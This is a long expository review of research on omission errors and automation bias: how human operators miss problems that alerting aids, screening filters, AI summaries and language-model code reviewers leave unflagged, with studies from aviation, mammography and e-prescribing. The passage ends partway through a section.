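# Errors of omission when automation decides what reaches the human operator

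## Omission errors and the two ways automation can cause them

A driver who follows a navigation aid can miss an exit because the aid gave no instruction to turn, even though the exit sign was in plain view. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, call this an omission error, in which a person fails to respond to a real problem because an automated system did not flag it. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes a case in which a computer tool highlights targets on a radar screen but leaves one unmarked. An experienced operator may then miss that target, though the same operator would have found it on a screen with no highlighting.

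The opposite mistake is the commission error, in which a person acts on an automated alert or recommendation that is wrong. For example, the driver turns past a no-entry sign into a one-way street because the aid gave the instruction. Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on a series of experiments, attributes both errors to automation bias, which means using automated cues instead of searching for information and weighing it oneself. Commission errors are easier to find afterwards because the alert and the action leave a record, while an omission error involves neither and often goes unnoticed until it has consequences.

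### Misses, sensitivity and thresholds

A miss, or false negative, is a real problem that the automation or the person fails to detect. Alberdi and colleagues distinguish the tool's misses from those of the person and tool together. If the radar tool leaves a target unmarked but the operator spots it, only the tool has missed it. Safety depends on how often the person and tool together miss a problem, which engineers can't determine from the tool's specification.

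Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a tool or a person detects. In one of Skitka's experiments, students watched simulated flight instruments with an aid that alerted them to 94 of the 100 events that required a response, so its sensitivity was 94%. Students could make an omission error on the other six events. Lawyers who search large collections of documents call sensitivity "recall", but in breast screening "recall" means asking a woman to come back for further tests.

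Many automated systems score each case and flag those that score at or above a threshold. Suppose a bank scores card payments from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud and sets the threshold at 80. An honest payment that scores 83 becomes a flagged case, which the system marks for attention, while a fraudulent payment that scores 74 becomes a cleared case, which the system treats as needing none. A threshold of 70 would catch the fraud but also flag more honest payments. Alberdi and colleagues describe this trade-off for alerting tools in general, noting that greater sensitivity usually brings more false prompts and that most organisations can respond to only so many alarms, since each response takes resources. Whoever sets the threshold is therefore also choosing how many real problems the system will leave unflagged, even if they don't think of it that way.

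### Reliance, compliance and complacency

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished two responses to a warning system. Compliance means acting because the system gives an alert, and reliance means doing nothing because it is silent. Office workers comply with a fire alarm when they leave the building because it sounds, and they rely on it when they keep working because it is silent. Both responses are usually sensible, but Alberdi and colleagues point out that undue compliance leads to commission errors and undue reliance leads to omission errors.

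Reliance also requires that the person failed to act because the aid was silent. A driver lost in thought, who would have missed the exit with or without the aid, has not relied on it. A single incident therefore rarely proves an omission error, because the investigator needs to know what the person would have done without the automation. To test this, Skitka had a second group of students watch the same instruments without an aid. This group missed fewer of the six critical events than the group with the aid.

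Complacency is the most contested of these terms. One definition, which researchers could in principle measure, is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants. By this definition, a supervisor who tests an alarm once a month is complacent if the alarm fails every week, but not if it fails once in ten years. Everyday usage is looser and implies blame. Alberdi and colleagues found no general agreement on what complacency is or how to measure it, and they report two objections to the word. Neville Moray held that it blames the operator when the trouble often lies in the tool. Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon argued that operators may know a tool is unreliable and still depend on it, to save their attention for other work. Alberdi and colleagues' own study of breast screening fits these doubts, since it found signs of automation bias that could exist alongside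 readers' stated mistrust of the software. An omission error therefore does not prove that the operator was complacent, or even that they trusted the tool.

### Advisory aids and screening filters

Two arrangements produce omission errors. An advisory aid flags some cases, but the person can still see all of them. A screening filter passes some cases to the person and withholds the rest.

The breast-screening software that Alberdi and colleagues studied is an advisory aid. A trained reader examines the whole mammogram, an X-ray image of the breasts, and the software marks areas that might be cancerous. Its designers intended the marks to help readers find some cancers they would otherwise overlook, and never to cause a reader to overlook one. The marks take nothing out of the image, but they can still lead a reader to miss a cancer. The reader may search less of the image, or may want stronger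 evidence than usual before acting on a suspicious feature that the software left unmarked.

Now suppose that the software reads every mammogram first and sends the reader only the suspicious ones. If it clears an image that shows a cancer, the reader never sees that image, so the screening programme misses the cancer even if the reader judges every flagged image correctly. The miss results from decisions by the people who designed the filter and set its threshold, perhaps months before the woman had her X-ray.

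Much of the older vocabulary presupposes an advisory aid. In Alberdi and colleagues' account of the aviation research, omission errors happen "despite non-automated indications of problems", as when a gauge shows a fault and the pilot does not act on it. When automation filters what reaches the operator, no such indication gets through. This can still reasonably be called an omission error, since a real problem got no response because the automation did not flag it. But psychology explains little of it, because operators show no bias by missing a problem they had no chance to see.

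The remedies differ for the same reason. Training and accountability act on the person at the screen, so they cannot help with cases that person never sees. To reduce a filter's omissions, an organisation has to change the filter, lower its threshold or examine the cases it cleared. The usual method of examination is an audit sample, in which people check randomly chosen cleared cases to estimate how many problems the filter missed. These omissions are also harder to measure. Researchers can show the same mammograms to readers with and without the software's marks and compare the results, but the cases a filter withholds have no human judgement to compare until someone reviews them.

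Writers on the subject do not always make this distinction. Alberdi and colleagues class both spell-checkers and the alarm-filtering systems of industrial control rooms as alerting systems. A spell-checker underlines words but leaves all the text visible, while an alarm filter may use alarm suppression, which means keeping an alarm from the operator even though its triggering condition is present. This difference matters more for preventing omission errors than what the two systems have in common.

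### Queues, summaries and other mixed cases

Many systems fall between the two arrangements. To place one, it helps to ask what a person would have to do to see a cleared case and whether the job leaves time to do it.

St. John, Manes and colleagues (2004), in *Heuristic Automation for Decluttering Tactical Displays*, tested a naval air-defence display on which an algorithm continuously rated aircraft for threat and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones. An aircraft that the algorithm underrated became fainter but stayed on the screen. The algorithm was therefore still an advisory aid, though it strongly guided the operator's attention.

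Omissions are harder to recognise when software only reorders a queue. A complaints office might receive 500 cases a day, use software to rank them by urgency, and have enough staff to read 300. The software deletes nothing and any employee could open the case ranked 450th, but nobody does, because another 500 arrive the next day. The vendor can truthfully call the product a prioritisation aid, but for the person whose complaint is ranked 450th, it works as a screening filter. Its threshold is the point in the ranking where staff run out of time, so it shifts whenever someone is off sick. If the office catches up at the weekend, the lower-ranked cases are delayed but not missed.

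Summaries raise a similar difficulty. Suppose a manager reads an AI-written summary of a forty-page inspection report, and the summary leaves out a warning about a cracked beam. The manager can open the full report with one click, but nothing in the summary gives them a reason to. Small amounts of extra effort like this do change what people do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when the correction took extra effort. Effort probably matters at least as much for the manager, who would first have to find the error, while the participants had it in front of them.

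In industrial plants, operators can miss a failure even when the raw information is visible. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, observed that automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it. If a tank leaks, for instance, a controller that holds the level constant will let in more liquid, and the level gauge will look normal. The trend becomes apparent only when the controller can no longer keep up. Bainbridge also wrote that large plants have so many control loops that an operator cannot get to the right part of the plant quickly without alarms. If an alarm is suppressed, the reading may still be available, but on a screen that the operator has no reason to open.

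### How the concepts developed

Investigators used complacency to explain accidents before researchers studied it in experiments. In 1981, Earl Wiener, who studied human factors in aviation, presented a paper titled "Complacency: is the term useful for air safety?" at a Flight Safety Foundation seminar. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the term's place in safety investigations, cites Wiener's paper alongside a definition it calls paradoxical, in which experience, training and knowledge all contribute to complacency. Investigators can do little with a cause that arises from the same things airlines provide to prevent accidents, so the term needed supporting research before it could explain much.

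Bainbridge shifted attention from the operator's character to the operator's job. Designers install automatic control because it does the work better than a person, then ask a person to check that it is working. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for rare faults, which raises the question of "who notices when the alarm system is not working properly". The operator probably won't notice if the system has run acceptably for a long time.

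The obvious fixes have the same problem. Managers can require operators to keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers can display the correct values next to the actual ones, but operators will not watch a display on which failure is very rare. A computer that can generate the correct values could also do the comparison itself. If the computer also works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge's short argument is conceptual, with examples from process plants and flight decks, and does not include measurements of how often operators miss things.

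Researchers began counting omission errors in the 1990s. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the phrase "automation bias" in a study of pilots in a simulated flight, where they found both omission and commission errors. A 1996 chapter by Mosier and Skitka defined the bias as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly searching for and processing information. This concept was more practical than "complacency" because an experimenter can make an aid fail to report a fault and record whether the person responds, whereas nobody can directly observe a contented state of mind.

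The concepts of reliance and compliance came from related research on warnings. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students tried to detect a visual signal using an indicator that either gave a warning or did not. They adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were and kept responding to worthless ones throughout. The results tentatively suggested that trust in a warning system has two dimensions. A nurse who answers every alarm from a patient monitor but still checks on the patients between alarms shows high compliance and low reliance. In a later paper, Meyer developed the suggestion into a framework in which the response to a warning depends on the task, the operator and what an ideal decision-maker would do.

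Until 2010, research on complacency and research on automation bias had developed largely separately. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review published that year, combined the two literatures and concluded that the phenomena overlap, that attention is central to both, and that both affect experts as well as novices.

Most of this work concerned aircraft, industrial plants and laboratory simulations of them. The same arrangements now exist in offices, hospitals and online platforms, where AI ranks, screens and summarises material that people used to read for themselves. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of American workers using general-purpose AI rose from 30% in December 2024 to 46% by the middle of 2025, and that automation bias also appears in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

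## What people miss when an automated aid stays silent

To find out how many omissions an aid causes, researchers compare how often people miss the same events with and without it. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick did this in a 1999 paper, using the simulated flight instruments that Skitka also described for NASA. Others have since tried similar comparisons with doctors, medical students and programmers.

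### Students and pilots in simulated flight

Each of the 80 students worked alone through eight trials of just over eight minutes. Their main task was to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target using a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. If they didn't respond to a gauge within ten seconds, it went back to normal. For half the students, an aid announced 94 of the 100 events and gave instructions for responding. The other six still appeared on the map and gauges as usual.

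Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aided students missed these events even though they knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right, and all of them correctly recalled the point about the gauges afterwards. They also underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it had announced about 81% of events when it had announced 94%.

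The NASA report's discussion misstates the aided group's accuracy on the six events as 65%. The group missed an average of 2.44 events, so its accuracy was 59%, which matches the 41% error rate in Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), a trade-press account of the published paper. The 65% probably comes from the other half of the experiment, in which the aid gave six false instructions and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, or 65%.

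Despite these errors, the aid helped overall. Aided students responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events and unaided students to 83.68. These totals understate the benefit because, to add up, the unaided group's total must include full credit for the six events at which the aided group received a false instruction. Leaving those six out widens the aided group's lead from about five events to about nine. But the aid did not improve performance on the joystick task, and aided students found the work just as difficult as unaided students did.

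The unaided students caught 97% of the six critical events, which is oddly high given that they responded correctly to only about 82% of the 88 ordinary events. Part of the difference may come from the scoring. Skitka counted any response to a critical event, even a wrong one, as noticing it, but an ordinary event required the correct response. The critical events may also have been easier to spot. The comparison between the two groups still holds because both faced the same events under the same scoring rule, but 3% probably underestimates how much people miss when they monitor instruments unaided.

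Students in a cubicle have no flying experience and little at stake, but a simulator study of airline pilots, published by Mosier and colleagues in 1998, also found omission rates of up to 55%. Professional training therefore does not prevent such errors. The study can't show how many of them the automation caused, because the experimenters varied how accountable the pilots were for their performance and had no condition without the automation for comparison.

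The pilots' accounts of their own behaviour were unreliable. Aviation Today reported that nearly all of them shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, then said in a questionnaire that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. Pilots also tended to remember supporting cues that had not been there. If an airline asks its crews whether they check the instruments when an alert appears, or when none does, their answers may therefore be sincere but wrong.

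### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In breast screening, researchers have used real cases and real software failures. In a British clinical trial, 50 film readers judged 180 sets of mammograms twice, once with marks from detection software and once without. The marks made no significant difference to the share of cancers the readers caught or the share of healthy women they recalled for further tests. But the software had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too few to estimate how its misses affected the readers.

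For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues assembled a harder set of 60 cases. Thirty contained a cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those, leaving nine unmarked and marking only the wrong places on 11. Twenty readers from the trial judged the set with the software's output. They recalled 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the trial. The researchers had not planned an unaided group, but this result was so low that they had 19 other readers judge the same films without the software to see whether the cases were simply difficult.

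The share of correct decisions in the two groups was as follows.

| Type of case | With the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The cases were difficult, and the software seems to have made them harder. Six experienced readers later helped identify six of the cancers as probably undetectable on an X-ray. Excluding those six, readers with the software caught 33% of the cancers it left unmarked, compared with 54% for readers without it.

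The two groups of readers were not strictly comparable, because the researchers designed the second study in reaction to the first and so could not assign readers at random. Twelve of the 20 aided readers were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 unaided ones. Radiologists were classed in the trial as more highly qualified than the other readers, so this imbalance should have favoured the aided group, but that group missed more cancers.

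A difference in caution is harder to rule out. The table shows that the aided readers recalled fewer women of every type, including those whose cancers the software had marked correctly, although that difference was not statistically significant. They may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If readers recall a woman when their suspicion passes some cut-off, and suspicion follows a bell curve within each type of case, then raising the cut-off by about a third of a standard deviation accounts reasonably well for the other four rows of the table. The same change would reduce detection of unmarked cancers from 46% to about 33%, whereas the researchers observed 21%. By this rough calculation, general caution could explain about half of the gap, and the missing marks would have to explain the rest.

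The unaided column shows that readers working without the software caught 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly but only 46% of those it had left unmarked. People and software evidently struggle with many of the same images. A hospital therefore could not rely on its readers to catch whatever the software misses, even if the marks had no effect on how the readers worked.

The readers also did not reliably notice that the software had got worse. Only ten of the aided readers returned a questionnaire about the new cases. Four thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, and five found its marks more useful than before because fewer of them were distracting. Those five were partly right, since aided readers made fewer unnecessary recalls among healthy women whose films had no marks. The reassurance of an unmarked film seems to have led readers to miss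 some cancers, but it also spared some women further tests.

The original trial avoided unequal groups by having each reader judge every case with and without the aid. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, Alberdi's team re-analysed the trial's data and found that the aid helped or harmed depending on the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests how an aid can cause some omissions and prevent about as many others, leaving no average effect.

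Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, also compared radiologists with themselves. The radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart, first without AI and then three times with results they believed came from AI. The experimenters had made up the results and labelled four cases of lung cancer "normal". The radiologists missed 2.7% of these cancers without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with the false results, depending on how the experimenters presented them.

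The rise is large, but it rests on four X-rays and five radiologists, after the researchers excluded a sixth who had seen through the cover story. The unaided session always came first. The word "Normal" also appeared on the image and the experimenter read it aloud, which is a more definite assurance than that of an aid that stays silent by leaving a mammogram unmarked.

### Medicines that should have triggered an alert

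Hospital prescribing software alerts doctors when they order a medicine that could harm the patient. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, had 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees prescribe for nine fictional patients each. Every patient's list of medicines included one that was clearly unsafe for them, with likely harm ranging from significant to potentially lethal. For three patients, the students knew the software would give no alerts. For another three it correctly warned about the unsafe medicine, and for the remaining three it failed to do so. The researchers assigned patients to these conditions at random.

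Students missed the unsafe medicine in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% of those with correct alerts and 77.8% of those where the alert failed. They could have checked every prescription in a standard drug reference, which was available in the software throughout. The researchers had also warned them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and had told them to always double-check.

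The 77.8% combines the effect of silence with any effect of a false alert, because whenever the software failed to warn about the unsafe medicine, it also displayed a false alert about a safe one. A student who had just dealt with that alert might well have felt that the software had found this patient's problem. In 64.3% of these scenarios, students withheld the safe medicine. Separating the two effects would have required a condition in which the software missed the unsafe medicine and displayed no other alert. The flight experiment does not have this flaw because Skitka's unannounced events and false instructions occurred separately.

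The instructions also differed. For the patients without alerts, the researchers specifically advised students to use the drug reference to find errors, so some of the gap between 49.1% and 77.8% may reflect a stronger prompt to search. In practice, working without alerts would often prompt a search too, because a doctor who knows that nothing is checking the prescription has a good reason to look things up.

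Lyell and colleagues expected students to depend more on the alerts when they were interrupted or given longer, more complicated cases, but found no such effect. The longer cases may not have been hard enough to show one, as even without alerts students missed about as many unsafe medicines in the short cases as in the long ones. Students' high error rate without alerts also limits how far the results apply to experienced doctors, who would presumably recognise more of the unsafe medicines unaided. Working alerts prevented slightly more missed unsafe medicines than failed alerts added. When all prescribing errors are counted, however, incorrect alerts added more errors than correct ones prevented. Correct alerts cut the total from 320 to 132, while incorrect ones raised it to 597, largely because students also withheld safe medicines after false alerts.

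### Tests with newer AI tools

A language model that reviews code is also an advisory aid, since it lists problems in a program that the developer can still read in full. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and collected 72 reviews from 29 developers. In a third of the reviews, developers worked from scratch, and in another third they started from a review by GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT.

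GPT-4's reviews listed 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from these reviews submitted reviews containing a median of 50%, the same as developers who started from scratch. Those who started with GPT-4 kept 89% of the problems it had listed and added few planted faults that it had missed. Their comments also clustered around the places it had pointed out, and together their reviews covered 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for reviews written from scratch.

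The AI review neither raised nor lowered the share of faults that reached the final review, which would usually count as a null result. But the developers had two chances to find each fault and did no better than with one. If they had found half of the faults that GPT-4 missed, the final reviews would have contained about 71% of the total. That may be too much to expect, since faults that the model missed could be hard for people to find too, as with the unmarked cancers. Developers with the AI review spent about as long on the task as those without it, so saving time does not explain the result. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4 and would miss fewer faults, though developers might search no harder for those that remained.

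*Is That Clear?* (2026) tested whether people find errors in a language model's responses more or less often when the model asks them clarifying questions. The researchers planted violations in the responses, and participants pointed these out in 38% of faulty responses when the model asked no questions and in 30% when it did, a difference that was not significant. Participants who got questions pointed out 23% of the violations next to something the model had asked about and 37% of the others. A question about one detail may have reassured them that the model had dealt with the passage around it. This explanation is tentative, because the share of violations that participants reported noticing did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

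In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 40% of the false negatives and 51% of the false positives that the researchers had planted. Students in Lyell and colleagues' study also made somewhat more omission errors than commission errors, but Skitka's students made more commission errors. Which error is more common probably depends on the task. In the teaching-video test, an expert can question a false positive by looking at what the AI pointed to, but has to search the video to find a false negative.

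One recent result suggests the opposite. In many breast-screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers whose first reader was an AI system with those whose first reader was a person. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. The second readers clearly did not defer to the software. But the AI matched the human first readers in sensitivity and raised more false alarms, so many of the errors the second readers corrected were probably false alarms rather than missed cancers.

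Several other recent experiments did not study omissions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, acknowledges that its design covers only errors of commission. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* showed nine readers false AI findings of aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) and found that the least experienced were swayed most. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people shown an AI system's suggestions adopted 61% of the wrong ones.

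Commission errors are easier to study than omission errors, because an experimenter can show a wrong suggestion and record whether the person accepts it. Measuring omissions requires a comparison with unaided performance and enough unflagged problems to count. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reflects this imbalance, since it bases its statement that people overlook unflagged problems on research with older, non-AI systems.

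### Failure rates, short sessions and students

In the flight, prescribing and chest X-ray studies, experimenters chose which problems the aid would leave unflagged, so they could separate the effect of the aid from the difficulty of the problem. The mammography and code-review studies used real software's mistakes. These are more realistic, but they tend to occur in cases that people also find hard, so interpreting them requires an unaided group.

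Almost all of these aids failed much more often than a commercial product should. Skitka's aid was wrong about 12 events in 100. The detection software missed two-thirds of the cancers in Alberdi and colleagues' set. When the prescribing software gave alerts, they were wrong for half of the patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, makes the same point about an experiment in which a simulated mammography aid gave the wrong category for 12 of 40 images. Radiologists' accuracy on those images fell sharply, from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced, but the review warns against applying such figures directly to practice.

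This could distort the results in either direction. Frequent failures give people a chance to learn to check, which would make omissions rarer in the laboratory than at work. But the experimenters usually told participants that the aid was accurate, and Alberdi and colleagues' readers had learned from the earlier trial that the software rarely missed a cancer. Some of their reliance would have been reasonable if the aid had been as accurate as they believed. Lyell and colleagues add that more accurate automation tends to produce more automation bias, so a better product might fail less often while its users miss a larger share of its failures.

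Student samples are less of a problem than in 1999, because radiologists and professional developers have since shown similar behaviour. The short length of the experiments remains a weakness. Skitka's students used the aid for just over an hour. A radiologist who uses the same software for five years may learn which cancers it tends to miss, or may gradually lose the habit of searching unmarked films, and an hour-long experiment can't show which is more likely.

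Counting missed events also does not show what the person did before missing them. A reader who barely searched an unmarked film would have recorded the same decision not to recall the patient as one who saw something suspicious and dismissed it.

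## Why people stop checking for themselves

A person using an automated aid may fail to act on an unflagged problem because they never looked at it, looked at it without noticing anything wrong, or noticed it and decided it wasn't serious enough. Each cause calls for a different remedy. A more prominent gauge might help a pilot who wasn't looking, but a similar change won't help a radiologist who saw a shadow and dismissed it.

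### Attention moves to other tasks

Most people who monitor automation also have other work competing for their attention. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this competition in two experiments in which 40 people used a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants tracked a target by hand and managed the aircraft's fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants had to catch themselves.

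Over four 30-minute sessions, the routine's reliability stayed high, stayed low, or switched between the two every ten minutes. People whose routine stayed at one level caught 33% of the malfunctions it missed, compared with 82% for people whose routine switched. The difference emerged after about 20 minutes. The regular changes probably kept reminding people that the routine could get worse. The routine's average accuracy can't explain the difference, because people whose routine switched should then have done about as well as the average of the other two groups.

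When monitoring was their only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. This shows that they could recognise a malfunction, and it limits how much of the effect boredom can explain. *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, a recent commentary on research in psychology and neuroscience, argues that perfect vigilance is impossible for anyone. That may be true over a long shift, but in these sessions people watched well enough until they also had to fly and manage fuel.

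The routine failed far more often than real equipment does, so Molloy and Parasuraman later tested a single failure. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), they compared people who had a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one together with other work. People with the simple task, and those who combined the complex task with other work, were more likely to notice the failure in the first ten minutes of a half-hour session than in the last ten. Those who had only the complex task did equally well in both periods. One interpretation is that the simple task was too dull to hold people's attention, while other work drew attention away from the complex one. In both cases, monitoring got worse within half an hour, before participants had seen the automation fail.

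Experience does not remove the problem. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked reliably, it improved their performance and reduced their mental workload. When it was imperfect, the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. One conflict is weak evidence of how often controllers would miss others, but the results are informative together because organisations buy such aids partly to free people's attention for other work, and some of that attention will come from the task the aid now helps with.

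### Looking without noticing

Moving automated gauges to where people are already looking may not be enough to stop them from missing failures. In 1997, Duley and colleagues used the same kind of flight simulation but superimposed the automated monitoring task on the manual one, so that both occupied a single display. Participants still missed failures of the automation, which suggests that looking elsewhere was not the only cause.

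Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain sight because one's attention is on something else. It makes it harder to verify that people are checking. An eye tracker can record that a pilot's gaze crossed a gauge, and a computer log can record that a doctor opened a page, but neither shows that the person took in what was there.

Both problems can be measured in the prescribing experiment with 120 medical students, because the software logged every visit to its drug reference. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) used these logs to compare what students looked up with what they missed. The analysis left out the scenarios with interruptions, so its error rates differ slightly from those in the original paper. The results for the unsafe medicine in each scenario were as follows.

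| | Without alerts | When the alert failed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the relevant reference | 47.1% | 15.4% |
| Missed the problem after opening it | 35.4% | 45.9% |
| Missed the problem without opening it | 57.5% | 82.8% |
| Missed the problem overall | 47.1% | 77.1% |

The page that students opened contained everything they needed to identify the error, and a pharmacist had helped check that it did. Yet when the alert failed, nearly half of those who opened the page still prescribed the unsafe medicine. Lyell and colleagues relate this to Manzey and others' suggestion that people with an automated aid may look at the right information but put less mental effort into processing it. A separate analysis of the same students is consistent with this. Those who made omission errors experienced a lower mental load than those who didn't, so overload doesn't explain their errors.

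### Fewer checks, and checks in the wrong place

The alerts also changed which medicines students looked up. When the software wrongly flagged a safe medicine and missed the unsafe one, students opened the drug reference for the safe medicine in 49% of scenarios and for the unsafe one in only 15%. A hospital that counted visits to the reference might therefore conclude that its doctors were checking prescriptions properly, even if they seldom looked up the medicines the software had missed.

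Students also spent less time reading references when they had alerts. In scenarios where they opened at least one reference, they spent an estimated 34% of their time on references without alerts, 27% when the alerts were wrong and 18% when the alerts were correct. Those who made omission errors spent 24.7% of their time on references, compared with 28.4% for those who didn't. That difference is small, and the experimenters did not control how long anyone read, so careful students may have both read more and known more. The evidence that alerts reduce checking is stronger because every student worked both with and without them, but students were advised to use the reference when they had no alerts, which probably explains some of the reduction.

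Students opened the relevant reference less often when the alert failed, but this explains only part of the rise in errors. If they had opened it as often as they did without alerts, but otherwise made errors at the rates in the right-hand column of the table, they would have missed about 65% of the unsafe medicines instead of 77%. That closes 12 points of the 30-point gap. The other 18 points arise because students missed more problems whether or not they opened the reference. Students who didn't open it caught 42.5% of the unsafe medicines without alerts but only 17.2% when the alert failed. They presumably gave less thought to a medicine that the software had let through, or assumed that the false alert was the problem they had to find.

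This calculation is rough, since students chose what to open and may have opened the page because they were already suspicious. But it suggests that making people consult a reference would not remove most of the effect.

The students had no time limit and no competing task, and Parasuraman and colleagues' participants monitored well under similar conditions. The difference in results may come from how much effort each check took. Checking in the flight simulation meant looking at a gauge on the same screen, while checking in the prescribing software meant opening an entry on each medicine and comparing it with the patient's history. People may skip such work even when they have time for it, especially if they believe the software has already done it.

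### How uneventful experience reduces checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, combines these findings in a model with two feedback loops. A person's attitude to technology and the automation's reliability together produce a tendency to check less. Whether the person acts on this tendency depends partly on how much other work they have.

In one loop, someone skips a check, saves some effort and sees nothing go wrong because the automation was right, so they become more likely to skip the next check. In the other, someone discovers that the automation has failed, trusts it less and starts checking more often. The variable routine in the 1993 experiment probably set off this second loop repeatedly, because participants who had got used to the automation performing well soon encountered a run of failures.

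At work, the two loops are rarely in balance. If an aid fails once in 1,000 cases, a check would find nothing in the other 999. The one failure can correct the habit of not checking only if the operator learns about it, which often doesn't happen with an omission error. This may explain why the review found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, since practice with a reliable aid consists mostly of cases that didn't need checking.

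People learn this way from uneventful experience even without automation. Aerossurance recounts a near miss on the railway near Doncaster, England, in May 2015. A team of track workers had walked back from their work along a line without incident while trains were still running, and after lunch they assumed they could do so again. The whole team later agreed that complacency had contributed, but their assumption was also an ordinary inference from what had happened earlier that day.

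*A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) supports the idea that learning could produce much of the effect. A connectionist model is a computer simulation in which simple units are linked by connections that change with experience. This one reproduced people's failure to detect automation errors, as well as the effects of variable reliability, task complexity and occasionally returning control to the operator. The simulation has no attitudes or feelings, so these results don't require contentment or laziness. This doesn't prove that people learn in the same way, since a different mechanism could produce the same pattern.

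### When checking less is reasonable

People who check less because the automation has nearly always been right may be making a sensible choice. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki raised this objection to research on complacency. An operator with several instruments cannot watch all of them continuously, and looking at a reliable one means neglecting something else. Even an operator who divides their attention perfectly will therefore miss some failures, so a missed failure alone does not show that the operator checked too little.

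To answer the objection, researchers need a standard for how often the person ought to check. Suppose a pharmacist can review prescriptions that software has cleared. Each review costs £2 in staff time, a dangerous prescription that reaches a patient causes £10,000 of harm on average, and a review always finds the danger. Reviewing a prescription is then worthwhile if

probability of danger × £10,000 > £2,

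or if more than one cleared prescription in 5,000 is dangerous. If the real rate is one in 20,000, the pharmacist should review none of them, even though every dangerous prescription that the software clears will reach a patient. If the rate is one in 1,000, a pharmacist who reviews none is complacent. Someone who looked only at a single harmed patient couldn't tell these two pharmacists apart.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this approach to a flight simulation with one automated task. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention and calculated which had the lowest. The result was the same however reliable the automation was. When the researchers applied the model to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than they could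 have. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency.

This result supports part of each side's case. Participants did fall short of a defensible standard, so Moray and Inagaki's objection doesn't fully excuse the participants, but complacency may not be why they fell short. The conclusion also depends on the costs in the model. For the pharmacist, unlike the simulated pilot, the software's failure rate determines whether checking is worthwhile at all.

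The students in Skitka's study thought their aid was less reliable than it was, and looking at a gauge took little effort, yet they still missed many of the events that the aid failed to announce. If they cared about catching those events, their own view of the aid gave them good reason to look more often. But they may not have cared very much, since missing an event in a laboratory had no serious consequences.

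Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance discusses, recommends asking how people perceive risk and how much of it they accept, instead of using the word "complacency". For example, a pharmacist who believes the danger is one in 20,000 when it is really one in 1,000 needs better information about the software. Another may know the true rate but skip reviews because the employer measures only how fast prescriptions go out, and better information will do little to change that.

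### Omission errors without too much trust

Alberdi and colleagues argued in a 2009 paper that an aid can cause omission errors even among people who don't trust it too much. Their diagram of possible causes includes reduced searching and changes in how people judge what they find, such as raising their threshold for acting on anything the aid has not flagged.

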